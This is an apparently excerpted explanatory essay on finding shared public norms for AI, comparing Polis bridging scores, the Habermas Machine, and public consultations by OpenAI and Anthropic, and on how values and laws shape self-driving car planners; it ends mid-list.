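Minorities within each community have the most to lose. A national setting would ignore the wide disagreement within each country. If most people around the woman with cancer condemned assisted dying, she would receive an answer based on their convictions. A developer could define smaller communities, or let her choose which one she belongs to, but then she might hear only what she already believes. A worldwide minimum could guarantee her accurate information about what the law allows in other countries, but some communities would see even that as interference.

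## How can norms shared across a divided public be found?

Public consultation can find rules that people can accept for different moral reasons, but it is often slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the United States changed the way it allocates donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, critics objected that the system might treat the elderly unfairly and overlook medical urgency. Patients and experts then gave numerous rounds of feedback on a new formula. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, which weighs ten variables, but by this account the process took 20 years.

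Newer methods promise an answer in weeks or even minutes. The table compares two of them with two older ones.

| Method | What goes in | What happens to it | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative poll | A sample's answers to questions the pollster wrote | The pollster counts the answers, often weighting them to match the population | The share of the public that holds each view |
| Citizens' assembly | The time of a few dozen or a few hundred people chosen by lot | Members hear experts, discuss the issue and vote | Recommendations, usually with reasons |
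| Bridging software | Short statements, and votes on them | A program groups people by their votes and looks for statements with support in every group | A ranking of statements and a map of the groups |
| AI-written group statement | A paragraph of opinion from each person | A language model drafts statements and predicts how each person would rank them | A text that the group can endorse or criticise |

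### Asking people before or after they discuss

A poll is the best way to learn what the whole public thinks now, because a good sample includes people who would never attend a meeting. But pollsters can ask only a few questions, and the answers depend on the wording and the options, as Bigman and Gray's surveys about driverless cars showed. A sample also has to represent a particular population. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) point out in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that for an AI system this could be users worldwide, a local community, experts or historically marginalised groups.

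Deliberation is structured discussion in which people hear reasons and may change their minds before deciding. Citizens' assemblies are the best-known form. France, Canada and Iceland have used them on national questions, and in 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected people to discuss the European Union's approach to AI. Assemblies are expensive, and some members may be heard more than others. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) note in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* that research on the effects of deliberation is mixed. Some studies find that it brings opinions together or improves decisions, and others find the opposite.

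The political scientist James Fishkin describes a "trilemma" among giving everyone an equal voice, including as many people as possible, and having them think carefully. A national vote achieves equality and inclusion without requiring much thought. A citizens' assembly can achieve equality and careful thought, but only among its members. Software developers hope to make careful discussion possible for far more people.

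### How Polis works

Polis is open-source software for large online consultations. It looks for bridging statements, which are statements that people support even though they disagree about other things. A Polis conversation informed Taiwan's rules on ride-hailing companies such as Uber, and the German political movement Aufstehen used the software to ask more than 33,000 people what it should stand for. A conversation has five steps:

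1. The organiser writes some short opening statements.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can submit statements of their own, up to 140 characters long, but cannot reply to anyone else's.
3. The software fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then places everyone on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together.
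4. It divides the people on the map into two to five groups.
5. It gives each statement a score based on its support in every group.

The groups come entirely from the votes, so Polis can find divisions that don't follow age or party. To calculate the score, the software estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree with the statement:

(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

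It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one-half for a group that hasn't voted yet. They make little difference once a group has cast many votes. The score is roughly the chance that people picked at random, one from each group, would all agree.

Suppose 100 people vote on how driverless cars should treat bicycles, and the software finds a group of 80 who mostly vote like impatient motorists and a group of 20 who mostly vote like cyclists.

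| Statement | Agree, out of 80 | Agree, out of 20 | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Driverless cars should not hold up traffic behind a bicycle." | 72 | 2 | 74% | (73/82) × (3/22) ≈ 0.12 |
| "Driverless cars should slow down to pass a bicycle, even if traffic has to wait." | 48 | 12 | 60% | (49/82) × (13/22) ≈ 0.35 |

An ordinary vote would favour the first statement, but Polis ranks the second higher because it has 60 per cent support in both groups. Even a small group can keep a statement's score low if its members are united against it. This is meant to prevent a large group from simply getting its way.

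### What the score misses

A vague statement can score well. If 78 of the 80 and 19 of the 20 agreed that "driverless cars should be careful around bicycles", it would score about 0.88, far above either of the others, but it would not help an engineer decide what to do. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a good measure of common ground should also account for how much an issue matters to the discussion, because some widely approved statements are less relevant.

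Agreement is also common on Polis. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 participants. Of the statements with ten or more votes from people other than their authors, 82 per cent drew more agreement than disagreement. This may be partly because of how the software chooses which statements to show. Its usual formula gives a statement that ten people have all supported 121 times the priority of one that ten people have all rejected, if the two are otherwise alike. The formula therefore favours proposals that everybody supports over those that everybody rejects, although both reveal shared norms.

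Gelauff found that a bug stopped Polis from using the formula between March 2025 and July 2026, so it gave all statements equal priority. Organisers in those months probably did not know they were running a different kind of consultation from the one the designers intended.

Scores also depend on how the software draws the groups. If it had divided the same 100 people into two groups of 50, with each statement's supporters spread evenly between them, the statement about not holding up traffic would have scored 0.53 and the one about slowing down 0.36. This would have reversed their order without anyone changing a vote.

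This is a practical problem because Polis's groups are partly a product of how the software works. It updates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the final groups depend on earlier groupings as well as the votes. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. The new numbers are not necessarily better, but organisers often present the number of groups as a discovery about the public. The software also always produces at least two groups, even if the public is undivided. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, adds that the standard technique Polis uses to draw its map was not designed for yes-or-no data.

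Even with fixed groups, people can disagree about what counts as bridging. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) imagine groups of 70 and 30 people and two statements with 60 supporters each. The first has 42 supporters in the large group and 18 in the small one, or 60 per cent of each. The second has 30 supporters in each group, which is 43 per cent of the large group and all of the small one. Leaving out the 1 and 2 that Polis adds to its counts, its method gives the first statement 0.36 and the second 0.43. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest level of support in any group, so it ranks the first statement higher, by 0.60 to 0.43.

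Polis's multiplication favors statements with more pairs of supporters from different groups. The second statement has 900 such pairs (30 × 30) and the first has 756 (42 × 18). Remesh favors equal levels of support across groups. Both are reasonable ideas of common ground, and choosing between them means deciding how much influence a small group should have.

Blair and colleagues propose measuring a statement's support across many divisions of the public instead of a single set of groups. For each of the other statements, their method divides people into those who approve of it and those who don't, then checks how much support the statement being tested has on both sides. It averages the results. In experiments, the new scores held up much better than Polis's when votes were missing. But each statement counts equally as a dividing line, so ten versions of one complaint would count ten times.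 Whoever writes or admits the statements would therefore still influence the result.

Organisers already have much of this influence. In the conversations Gelauff studied, organisers wrote a median of 23 opening statements and rejected about 45 per cent of the statements participants submitted. Large conversations account for much of that figure, and some rejections must have removed duplicates or abuse. Still, participants whose views are left off the list can only vote on other people's statements.

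Polis may also involve little deliberation. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, and fewer than one in ten came back for another. Participants see other people's positions but often not their reasons. Nor can the results be treated as a poll, since the organiser decides whom to invite and, as The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges, people may see results while they are still voting. Polis is most useful for finding proposals that might unite people, which a pollster or an assembly can then test. Austria did something like this in 2022, when five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants fed into a national citizens' assembly on climate.

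### The Habermas Machine

Polis can find a bridging statement only if somebody has written one, whereas the Habermas Machine, built mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, writes its own. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

In the experiments, groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short paragraph giving an opinion, and the system then worked in four steps:

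1. A language model drafted many possible group statements from the opinions.
2. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person had written.
3. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election and selected the best drafts. Participants ranked these themselves to choose a winner.
4. Participants wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used them to draft new statements, and the group ranked those too.

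The voting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote and avoids the trouble they cause in a Borda count. But it cannot correct a bad prediction. If the second model wrongly predicts which drafts someone with an unusual opinion would prefer, she may never see the one she would have liked best.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, most of them from an online recruitment site. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups in which one member wrote a group statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time.

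The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Their statements averaged 105 words, against 126 for the machine's, but participants endorsed the machine's statements more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. Independent raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in how fairly the two summarised the group's opinions. The machine's advantage may therefore be mostly that it writes better than an amateur and takes only seconds.

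Views also converged. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. This is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups of five, since each such switch adds 40 points to a group's score. The proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent in the first of three sets of participants, with similar rises in the others.

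Reading other people's opinions does not explain the change, because agreement did not rise among a separate set of 372 people who read and rated each other's opinions without receiving a group statement. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the quality of the written compromise matters more than whether a person or a machine writes it.

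The results for minorities are mixed. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29 per cent, in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave them 36 per cent. The researchers estimated these weights using a program's reading of the text, so the figures are only approximate. Participants' own views shifted more towards the majority, which grew in about 30 per cent of the discussions that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

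Tessler and colleagues then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. Over three one-hour sessions, small groups discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Participants did not hear from experts or have a fact-finding stage, so they lacked much of what normally informs an assembly.

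### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics think the Habermas Machine has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want discussion steered towards consensus, so a system that maximises agreement may interfere with the free exchange he valued. Palomo Hernández argues that the system's goal, training data and voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. She and Oleart also warn that such technical solutions can take the politics out of political questions.

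The criticism has some force because the participants never spoke to each other. They wrote to a machine and judged its replies, so they could endorse the same text without understanding their opponents any better. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. A system rewarded for winning endorsement might also learn to be vague, just as Polis's scoring can favour bland statements. Raters found the machine's statements more informative than the human ones, which is some evidence against this, but the human writers were amateurs.

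Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, which found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Using an AI mediator to find norms for AI could therefore drive away many of the people whose objections matter most.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues write that an organiser can make the system fairer by changing the voting rule, for instance to give minorities more weight. Anyone can inspect that rule, but the language models are more opaque, which the researchers admit could undermine the legitimacy of the result. An earlier version added up estimates of how much each person would like a statement, which made it easier to gain influence by exaggerating. Using rankings instead reduces this problem.

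The experiments used groups of no more than about five, and people in much larger groups would still have to read, write and return. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the main limit on scale and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This might bring in people who have no time to take part, but they would not hear the arguments themselves. If a representative changed its position, it would be unclear whether the person it represented would have done the same.

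Instead of looking for a single statement, some researchers have developed ways to choose a short list of statements that represents the main positions in proportion to their support. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which participants felt better represented by a summary produced with a method from voting theory than by one from Polis. A list of positions represents a divided public more accurately, but a car still needs one rule for passing bicycles.

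### Asking the public about AI

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, has run several consultations on AI, mostly online, under the name "alignment assemblies". In the best known, the project and the AI company Anthropic used Polis in 2023 to ask about a thousand US adults what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants agreed on most of the statements, but Polis also found two opinion groups. The agreement is the more meaningful result, since Polis always looks for at least two groups.

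The project later started Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations in which roughly a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and vote on each other's answers. In 2025 it reported that participants tended to trust AI chatbots more than the companies that make them, another sign that people's trust in a machine can differ from their trust in its makers. However, most countries had too few participants to give reliable national figures.

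In 2023 OpenAI awarded ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries had applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what the teams learned. OpenAI was reporting on a programme it had funded, although many of the lessons are unflattering.

Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI concludes that consultations should look for deeper values that are hard to change, and should be sensitive or frequent enough to detect real changes. But answers may vary because people who have never thought about how a chatbot should discuss vaccines make one up when asked, not because their opinions have changed. Asking them again would only measure the same uncertainty, whereas deliberation might help them form a view.

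Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were generally more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. As with the Moral Machine's volunteers, weighting the sample by age or income cannot correct for a difference in attitudes. Most teams also had serious difficulty reaching people with poor access to digital technology. In the Philippines, a team from the news organisation Rappler had trouble transcribing discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon because speech recognition software works less well in those languages.

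One of the ten teams turned points of agreement into a policy. Konya, Schirch and colleagues held large online discussions and used bridging to select points with support across groups (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023). The language model GPT-4 drafted policy clauses from these points, and experts and members of the public revised them before a final public vote. According to OpenAI, every guideline produced with American participants, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike.

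This is probably the best evidence from the programme that a divided public can agree on more than slogans. Some of the agreement was still easy to reach. One popular clause, with 85 per cent support on average, was roughly that the policy should change as new issues arise and understanding improves. The process also left out the views of a small group, present in every session, who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. If this group includes Democrats, Republicans and independents, a policy can be popular with all three and still override the group every time.

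### Can a small group speak for everyone?

A few dozen people chosen at random represent the public only roughly, even before they discuss anything. If 70 per cent of a 60-person panel supports a rule, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. People who agree to spend several weekends discussing AI probably also differ from those who decline.

A larger panel would reduce the random error, but successful deliberation moves the panel's views away from the public's. In the virtual assembly, support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from a minority to a narrow majority. If the 200 members represented the British public at the start, they no longer did on this question by the end. Defenders of deliberation reply that the panel is meant to show what the public would think if it had the same chance to consider the issue. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone else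 must then defer blindly to people whose reasoning they have not shared.

Voters in referendums sometimes accept a citizens' panel's recommendation and sometimes reject it. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended allowing abortion, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In Ontario, an assembly of 103 citizens voted 94 to 8 for a new electoral system, but 63 per cent of voters rejected it in 2007. Near-unanimity among people who had studied the question for months was a poor guide to what other Ontarians would accept. Those voters may have been badly informed, but they still had not consented to the change.

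Gilman argues in *Democratizing AI* that people trust processes they understand and influence. People outside a panel have had no influence on it, so its agreement is better evidence that a rule is reasonable than that the public has accepted it. That may be enough for a rule about a chatbot's tone. But a rule about how a car divides risk between its passengers and a cyclist affects people who cannot opt out, so it also needs approval by an elected body or a public vote.

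A developer can check whether a panel's agreement extends beyond its members by showing the rule and the panel's reasons to a new random sample of the public. If these people accept the rule after considering the arguments for a few minutes, the panel has probably found a norm that others can share. If they reject it, the developer has to find out whether they needed more time or had an objection that nobody on the panel raised.

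## How do contested values enter a self-driving car?

A driverless car follows its planning software, whatever rule the public approves. Engineers put values into that software when they choose its settings or the recorded driving it learns from, and lawmakers limit those choices. Few of these choices look like moral decisions, because most concern ordinary driving.

### Speed, distance and risk

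Whoever sets the speed of a self-driving fleet on streets lined with parked vehicles decides whether protecting pedestrians is worth a longer trip. Suppose a car takes half a second to react to a hazard and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It needs about 10 metres to stop from 20 mph and about 20 metres from 30 mph. If a child steps out 12 metres ahead, the car stops in time at 20 mph but hits her at about 23 mph if it was travelling at 30. Driving at 20 instead of 30 adds one minute per mile to the passengers' trip.

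Following distance and braking involve similar choices. Keeping a long gap makes a car less likely to hit the vehicle in front, but other drivers may cut in. Braking for every doubtful shape protects pedestrians but makes the car more likely to be hit from behind. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a summary from an ethics institute in Munich, notes that planning a path this way implicitly decides which road users face more risk.

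### Are crash dilemmas any use?

Public debate has focused on crashes in which the car must choose whom to hit. Himmelreich, in *Ethical challenges self driving cars will face every day*, calls these extreme situations a distraction from ordinary ones, where a whole city has to balance competing interests. He has also argued that such dilemmas are barely possible, because a car moving slowly enough to choose whom to hit can usually avoid the crash, while one moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose.

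Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion from the physics of tyres. A tyre has limited grip, so a car that swerves has less grip left for braking. She argues that, because the car would know so little in such an emergency, braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice. Even if she is right, somebody still has to decide how fast the car should drive and how close it should get to other people before an emergency begins.

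Other critics point out that the dilemmas treat outcomes as certain, whereas real drivers deal with probabilities. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* uses such dilemmas but concedes that they largely exaggerate the moral decisions cars will face, and it suggests studying questions such as how aggressively a car should overtake.

The best defence of the dilemmas is Keeling's (2019) *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that doesn't exist but still helps to predict how real gases behave. Simplified cases can likewise isolate what matters morally. In one example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A driverless car could accelerate into him, killing him but saving the crowd, or brake and let him hit them. Most people would presumably think it would be permissible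 for the car to brake. If so, reducing harm can't be all that matters, and the difference between doing harm and allowing it may matter too.

Keeling has a good reply to the point about probability. A planner compares risky options by multiplying the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it is. Dilemmas can help us judge how bad an outcome is, which probabilities alone don't settle.

His argument shows that dilemmas can help identify which considerations should count, but are less useful for deciding how much weight to give them in ordinary traffic. Someone who would never choose one person's death over another's may still accept a slightly higher risk to a stranger to get home sooner. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, asked 100 people recruited on a university campus to rate how relevant various considerations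 were. The ratings for four considerations, including the legality of the car's action and damage to the car, differed between life-threatening and ordinary situations.

Research on everyday driving is still limited. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, varied whether a driver had good or bad character, obeyed traffic rules, and caused a collision. In the first of their two studies, 457 professional ethicists judged low-stakes scenes from a written description or a video. The driver's character influenced judgments most consistently, and ethicists who favoured different moral theories tended to agree. This is encouraging for the search for shared norms, but ethicists who agree that a considerate driver behaves better than an aggressive one may still disagree about how much room to give a cyclist.

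### One overtaking manoeuvre, two rules

A planner needs a more exact rule to pass a cyclist while another car approaches. In this invented example, it can choose between two positions on the road. The figures are expected harm (probability times severity), in arbitrary units.

| Position | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Largest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, nearer the cyclist | 3.2 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
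| Y, nearer the oncoming car | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

A planner that minimises total harm picks X, and one that minimises the largest individual risk picks Y. Both rules are defensible, but in this case they assign nearly all the danger to different people.

Small changes can reverse the first result. Some people think anyone who brings a heavy machine onto the road should accept more of the risk. If the planner discounts the oncoming driver's risk by more than about 11 per cent for this reason, Y has the lower total. Y also has the lower total if engineers find they have underestimated the cyclist's risk at X by a tenth. Someone who saw the car change position would not know whether its makers had changed their values or corrected an error.

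The example leaves out the car's own passengers, who would also be hurt in a head-on collision. Counting them would favour X. It also leaves out the option of waiting behind the cyclist, which a planner would choose if it had to keep everyone's risk below 2.5 whenever possible.

### Programs with explicit weights

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built makes such choices explicit. It estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1, using the speeds and masses of the two road users, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle hit. The researchers fitted the estimates to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. They deliberately left out age and gender. This avoids favouring one kind of person over another, but it means the estimates don't reflect that a crash can kill an 80-year-old much more easily than a younger adult.

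Two terms in the planner's score are enough to show how the weights work. One is the average risk across road users, and the other is the average gap between each pair of them. In the invented example, X has an average of 1.75 and a gap of 2.9, while Y has an average of 1.9 and a gap of 2.2. If w₁ is the weight on the average and w₂ the weight on the gap, the planner picks X only when

1.75w₁ + 2.9w₂ < 1.9w₁ + 2.2w₂

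which means that w₁ must be more than about 4.7 times w₂. With equal weights, the planner picks Y.

The term for the worst-off depends on the most severe harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely. It therefore differs from minimising the largest individual risk, and could make the planner very cautious about a remote chance of a head-on crash. Another term gives less weight to risks to people responsible for the danger. Drivers of motor vehicles get a small share of responsibility however well they drive, because their vehicles are heavy. People who break traffic rules get more, although Geisslinger and colleagues leave open how much.

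They compared their planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks that each group of road users faced, the ethical planner produced much lower risks for pedestrians and cyclists and similar ones for the car. The simulated crashes gave weaker evidence, as there were few of them and harm to other road users was similar under both planners. The simulated traffic didn't react to the car, so the researchers switched off the responsibility term, probably the most controversial one.

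*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* reports an objection that some of the principles in Geisslinger's planner can directly oppose one another. Any set of several values can conflict, which is why the weights matter. The paper's own objection is that the planner considers risk only from the car's point of view. When a car cuts in from another driver's blind spot, its sensors may detect enough room, but the other driver doesn't know that and may be alarmed.

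To test whether this matters, the researchers simulated 683 scenarios with a car that minimised its own risk, everyone else's risk as they would see it, or both. Minimising both, rather than only its own risk, raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. At a T-junction, for example, the car waited for an approaching vehicle instead of turning in front of it. Minimising only other people's risk had the worst overall result because it put the car in so much danger.

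The exact percentages depend on assumptions. The researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car's movements, and those drivers never reacted to the car. Still, the results suggest that a car could protect others substantially while leaving its passengers only modestly worse off. Manufacturers may hesitate to accept even that, since people would rather ride in cars that put passengers first.

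### Weights from the public

Geisslinger and colleagues wanted society to choose the weights. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues tried to derive weights from people's choices. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university and excluded two who failed checks for attention and consistency. Four-fifths of the participants were between 18 and 24, and only 8 per cent relied mainly on a car.

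Each person considered 24 written scenarios and chose one of two actions the car could take, or neither. The actions differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's stage of life, legality and environmental damage. A statistical model scored each action by adding up weights. The table shows how some changes affected the score in life-threatening cases.

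| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| A death instead of a serious injury | −1.15 |
| Severe trauma instead of moderate distress | −0.55 |
| A severe legal violation by the car instead of a lawful action | −1.87 |
| A victim with no responsibility instead of full responsibility | −1.90 |

Taken literally, these weights would make a car kill someone lawfully rather than seriously injure someone by severely breaking the law, if the two actions were otherwise alike. Participants are unlikely to want this, since all of them said that physical harm should always count and 21 per cent said that legality never should. More likely, the experiment could not separate the weights well. Thirteen pairs of estimates in this part of the model were very strongly correlated, and the researchers dropped or merged some of them before testing its predictions.

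The simplified model correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between the two actions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agreement between participants was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If students at one university disagree this much, an average of their views can hardly represent the views of a whole country.

The researchers never asked participants to choose between an action that caused at most a minor injury and one that caused a serious injury or death. Based on a pilot study, they assumed that people would always choose the less harmful action, and wrote this into the model as a rule. The assumption is probably right when the outcomes are certain, but if the rule also applied to small probabilities of death, it could stop a car from driving at all.

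Gros and colleagues describe the model as a first step, and plan to show people its decisions and revise it in response. The law would also require some revisions. For example, participants wanted to protect younger people, but German law does not let a car act on that preference in an unavoidable crash.

### Germany's ban on choosing victims

The German ethics commission of 2017, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, had 14 members and wrote 20 rules. One rule allows driverless cars only if they are expected to cause less harm overall than human drivers. The commission also held that no standard rule for a real choice between one life and another could be beyond ethical doubt.

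Rule 9 nevertheless limits such choices. It bans distinctions by age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, and it forbids offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may still be justifiable. The rule also forbids people who take part in creating traffic risks from sacrificing people who do not, so a car may not protect its passengers by killing a bystander on the pavement.

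This reluctance to trade lives has roots in German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. It held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects to save other people.

Parliament put part of Rule 9 into the Road Traffic Act in 2021, when it allowed driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas. Their accident-avoidance systems must aim to prevent and reduce damage and must give human life the highest priority. If a danger to human life is unavoidable whichever way the car goes, the system may not weigh the people by personal characteristics. These rules conflict with several preferences that people expressed in the Moral Machine experiment:

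| Preference in the Moral Machine | Position in Germany |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Accepted |
| The young over the old | Forbidden |
| Women, the fit and people of high status | Forbidden |
| The larger group | The commission allowed general programming to reduce injuries but not the offsetting of victims, and the statute does not mention numbers |
| People crossing legally | Neither the commission's Rule 9 nor the statute settles whether breaking a traffic rule is a personal characteristic |

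Germany's ban may have more public support as a policy than the Moral Machine results suggest, because the Moral Machine made people choose a victim. When Bigman and Gray's American and British surveys also let people choose to have cars treat the young and old equally, most did.

Philosophers and lawyers still disagree about who should settle the remaining cases. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) reviews a book in which Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide whom cars should save, whether it wants to or not.

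Ordinary German traffic rules require drivers to take special care around children and older people, especially by slowing down and being ready to brake. Driverless cars must obey the same rules, so they must take age into account when choosing a speed but ignore it when choosing between victims. These requirements are consistent, because slowing down for a child does not require endangering somebody else. But the difference shows why priorities from crash dilemmas can't simply be applied to everyday driving.

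The ban on personal characteristics does not help a planner choose between X and Y, since the planner would have to treat the cyclist and the driver alike whatever their age. A more helpful traffic rule requires drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in a town and 2 metres outside one. If X would bring the car closer than that, it is illegal, and if Y is too dangerous, the car has to wait. The law then puts the cyclist's safety ahead of the passengers' time, and nobody has to calculate a weight.

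### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows Britain's government to authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. What counts as safe enough depends largely on a statement of safety principles, which ministers must write after consulting organisations that represent businesses, road users and road safety. In writing the principles, ministers must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall.

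A competent and careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. British courts already use this standard to judge dangerous and careless driving. But careful drivers differ about when to overtake, and a court usually has to decide only whether someone fell below the standard, not which of several acceptable choices was best.

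The requirement to improve road safety overall doesn't settle how to share the risk among road users. Suppose human drivers in a hypothetical region kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 cyclists a year, and driverless cars would change those figures to 40 and 25. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 65, but cycling would become more dangerous. Ministers could write a principle against such an outcome, but the Act's two general aims do not clearly rule it out.

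The government asked for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the principles would still be in preparation in late 2026. London operators therefore received their first licences, in August 2026, before Britain had made its most important decision about acceptable risk.

The Act has no equivalent of Germany's ban on personal characteristics. The Act's standard largely avoids the Moral Machine's question, because nobody expects a careful driver to compare the ages of two pedestrians while braking. The Highway Code, Britain's guide for road users, says more about ordinary risk. Since 2022 it has said that those who can do the greatest harm have the greatest responsibility to reduce danger to others. It also advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when passing cyclists at up to 30 mph, and more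 at higher speeds. Both favour Y, but neither specifies what weight a planner should use.

### What the public can see

Operators publish much more about crashes than about priorities. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, publishes its crash figures alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Its researchers reported that, in 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists than estimated for human drivers. American regulators also publish crash reports that companies must file, though companies can withhold some details as confidential.

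Figures for each kind of road user could reveal the problem in the British example, where total deaths fall but cyclists become worse off. But they cannot show how the software weighs one person's risk against another's. Waymo's improvement might be smaller for cyclists because they are harder to predict, because human drivers already avoid them better, or because the car puts less weight on their safety.

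No major robotaxi operator appears to publish those weights. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has published formulas for safe distances, but they don't cover how to divide any remaining risk. A 2014 Google patent comes closer, describing a method for deciding whether a car should move to get a better view of the road. Its worked example treats hitting a pedestrian as five times as bad as being hit by an oncoming vehicle, but the example may not match the software in any real car.

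Some companies may have no number to publish for how much a cyclist's safety counts against a passenger's. Many newer systems learn to drive largely by imitating recorded human driving. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* discusses this approach and proposes training the systems to drive as a person with good practical judgment would. The priorities in such a system come from which drivers the company chose to imitate and how it corrected the result, so even its engineers might be unable to quantify them.

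Regulators could still test what the car does. They could run the same overtaking manoeuvre many times, varying the traffic and the width of the road, and publish how much room the car leaves and how long it waits. Cyclists could then judge the result without understanding the software. Independent tests would also avoid relying on the company's own account, which proved unreliable in the Cruise case. In 2017, the German commission similarly recommended that the principles for programming driverless cars be made public and reviewed by independent experts.

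## How does public input change a language model?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked roughly a thousand people to help with a model specification, a written statement of how a language model should behave. The answers led to changes in both cases, but the companies' own researchers decided what counted as an answer and how to use it.

### A constitution from the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project held a public consultation on Polis and used the participants' statements to train a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) believe it was the first consultation used in this way.

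The 1,002 participants resembled US adults in age, gender, income and region. To qualify, they also needed to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The researchers added this filter because pilot participants recruited without it had submitted a lot of unusable material. They expected the filter to introduce little bias, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But people can hear of a technology without being interested enough to discuss it and read about it, so the sample probably left out many people who pay little attention to AI.

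The consultation produced a constitution in four steps:

1. Participants voted on 21 opening statements and on each other's suggestions. They had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. In all they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
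3. They ranked these by Polis's score for support across opinion groups and kept the highest until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
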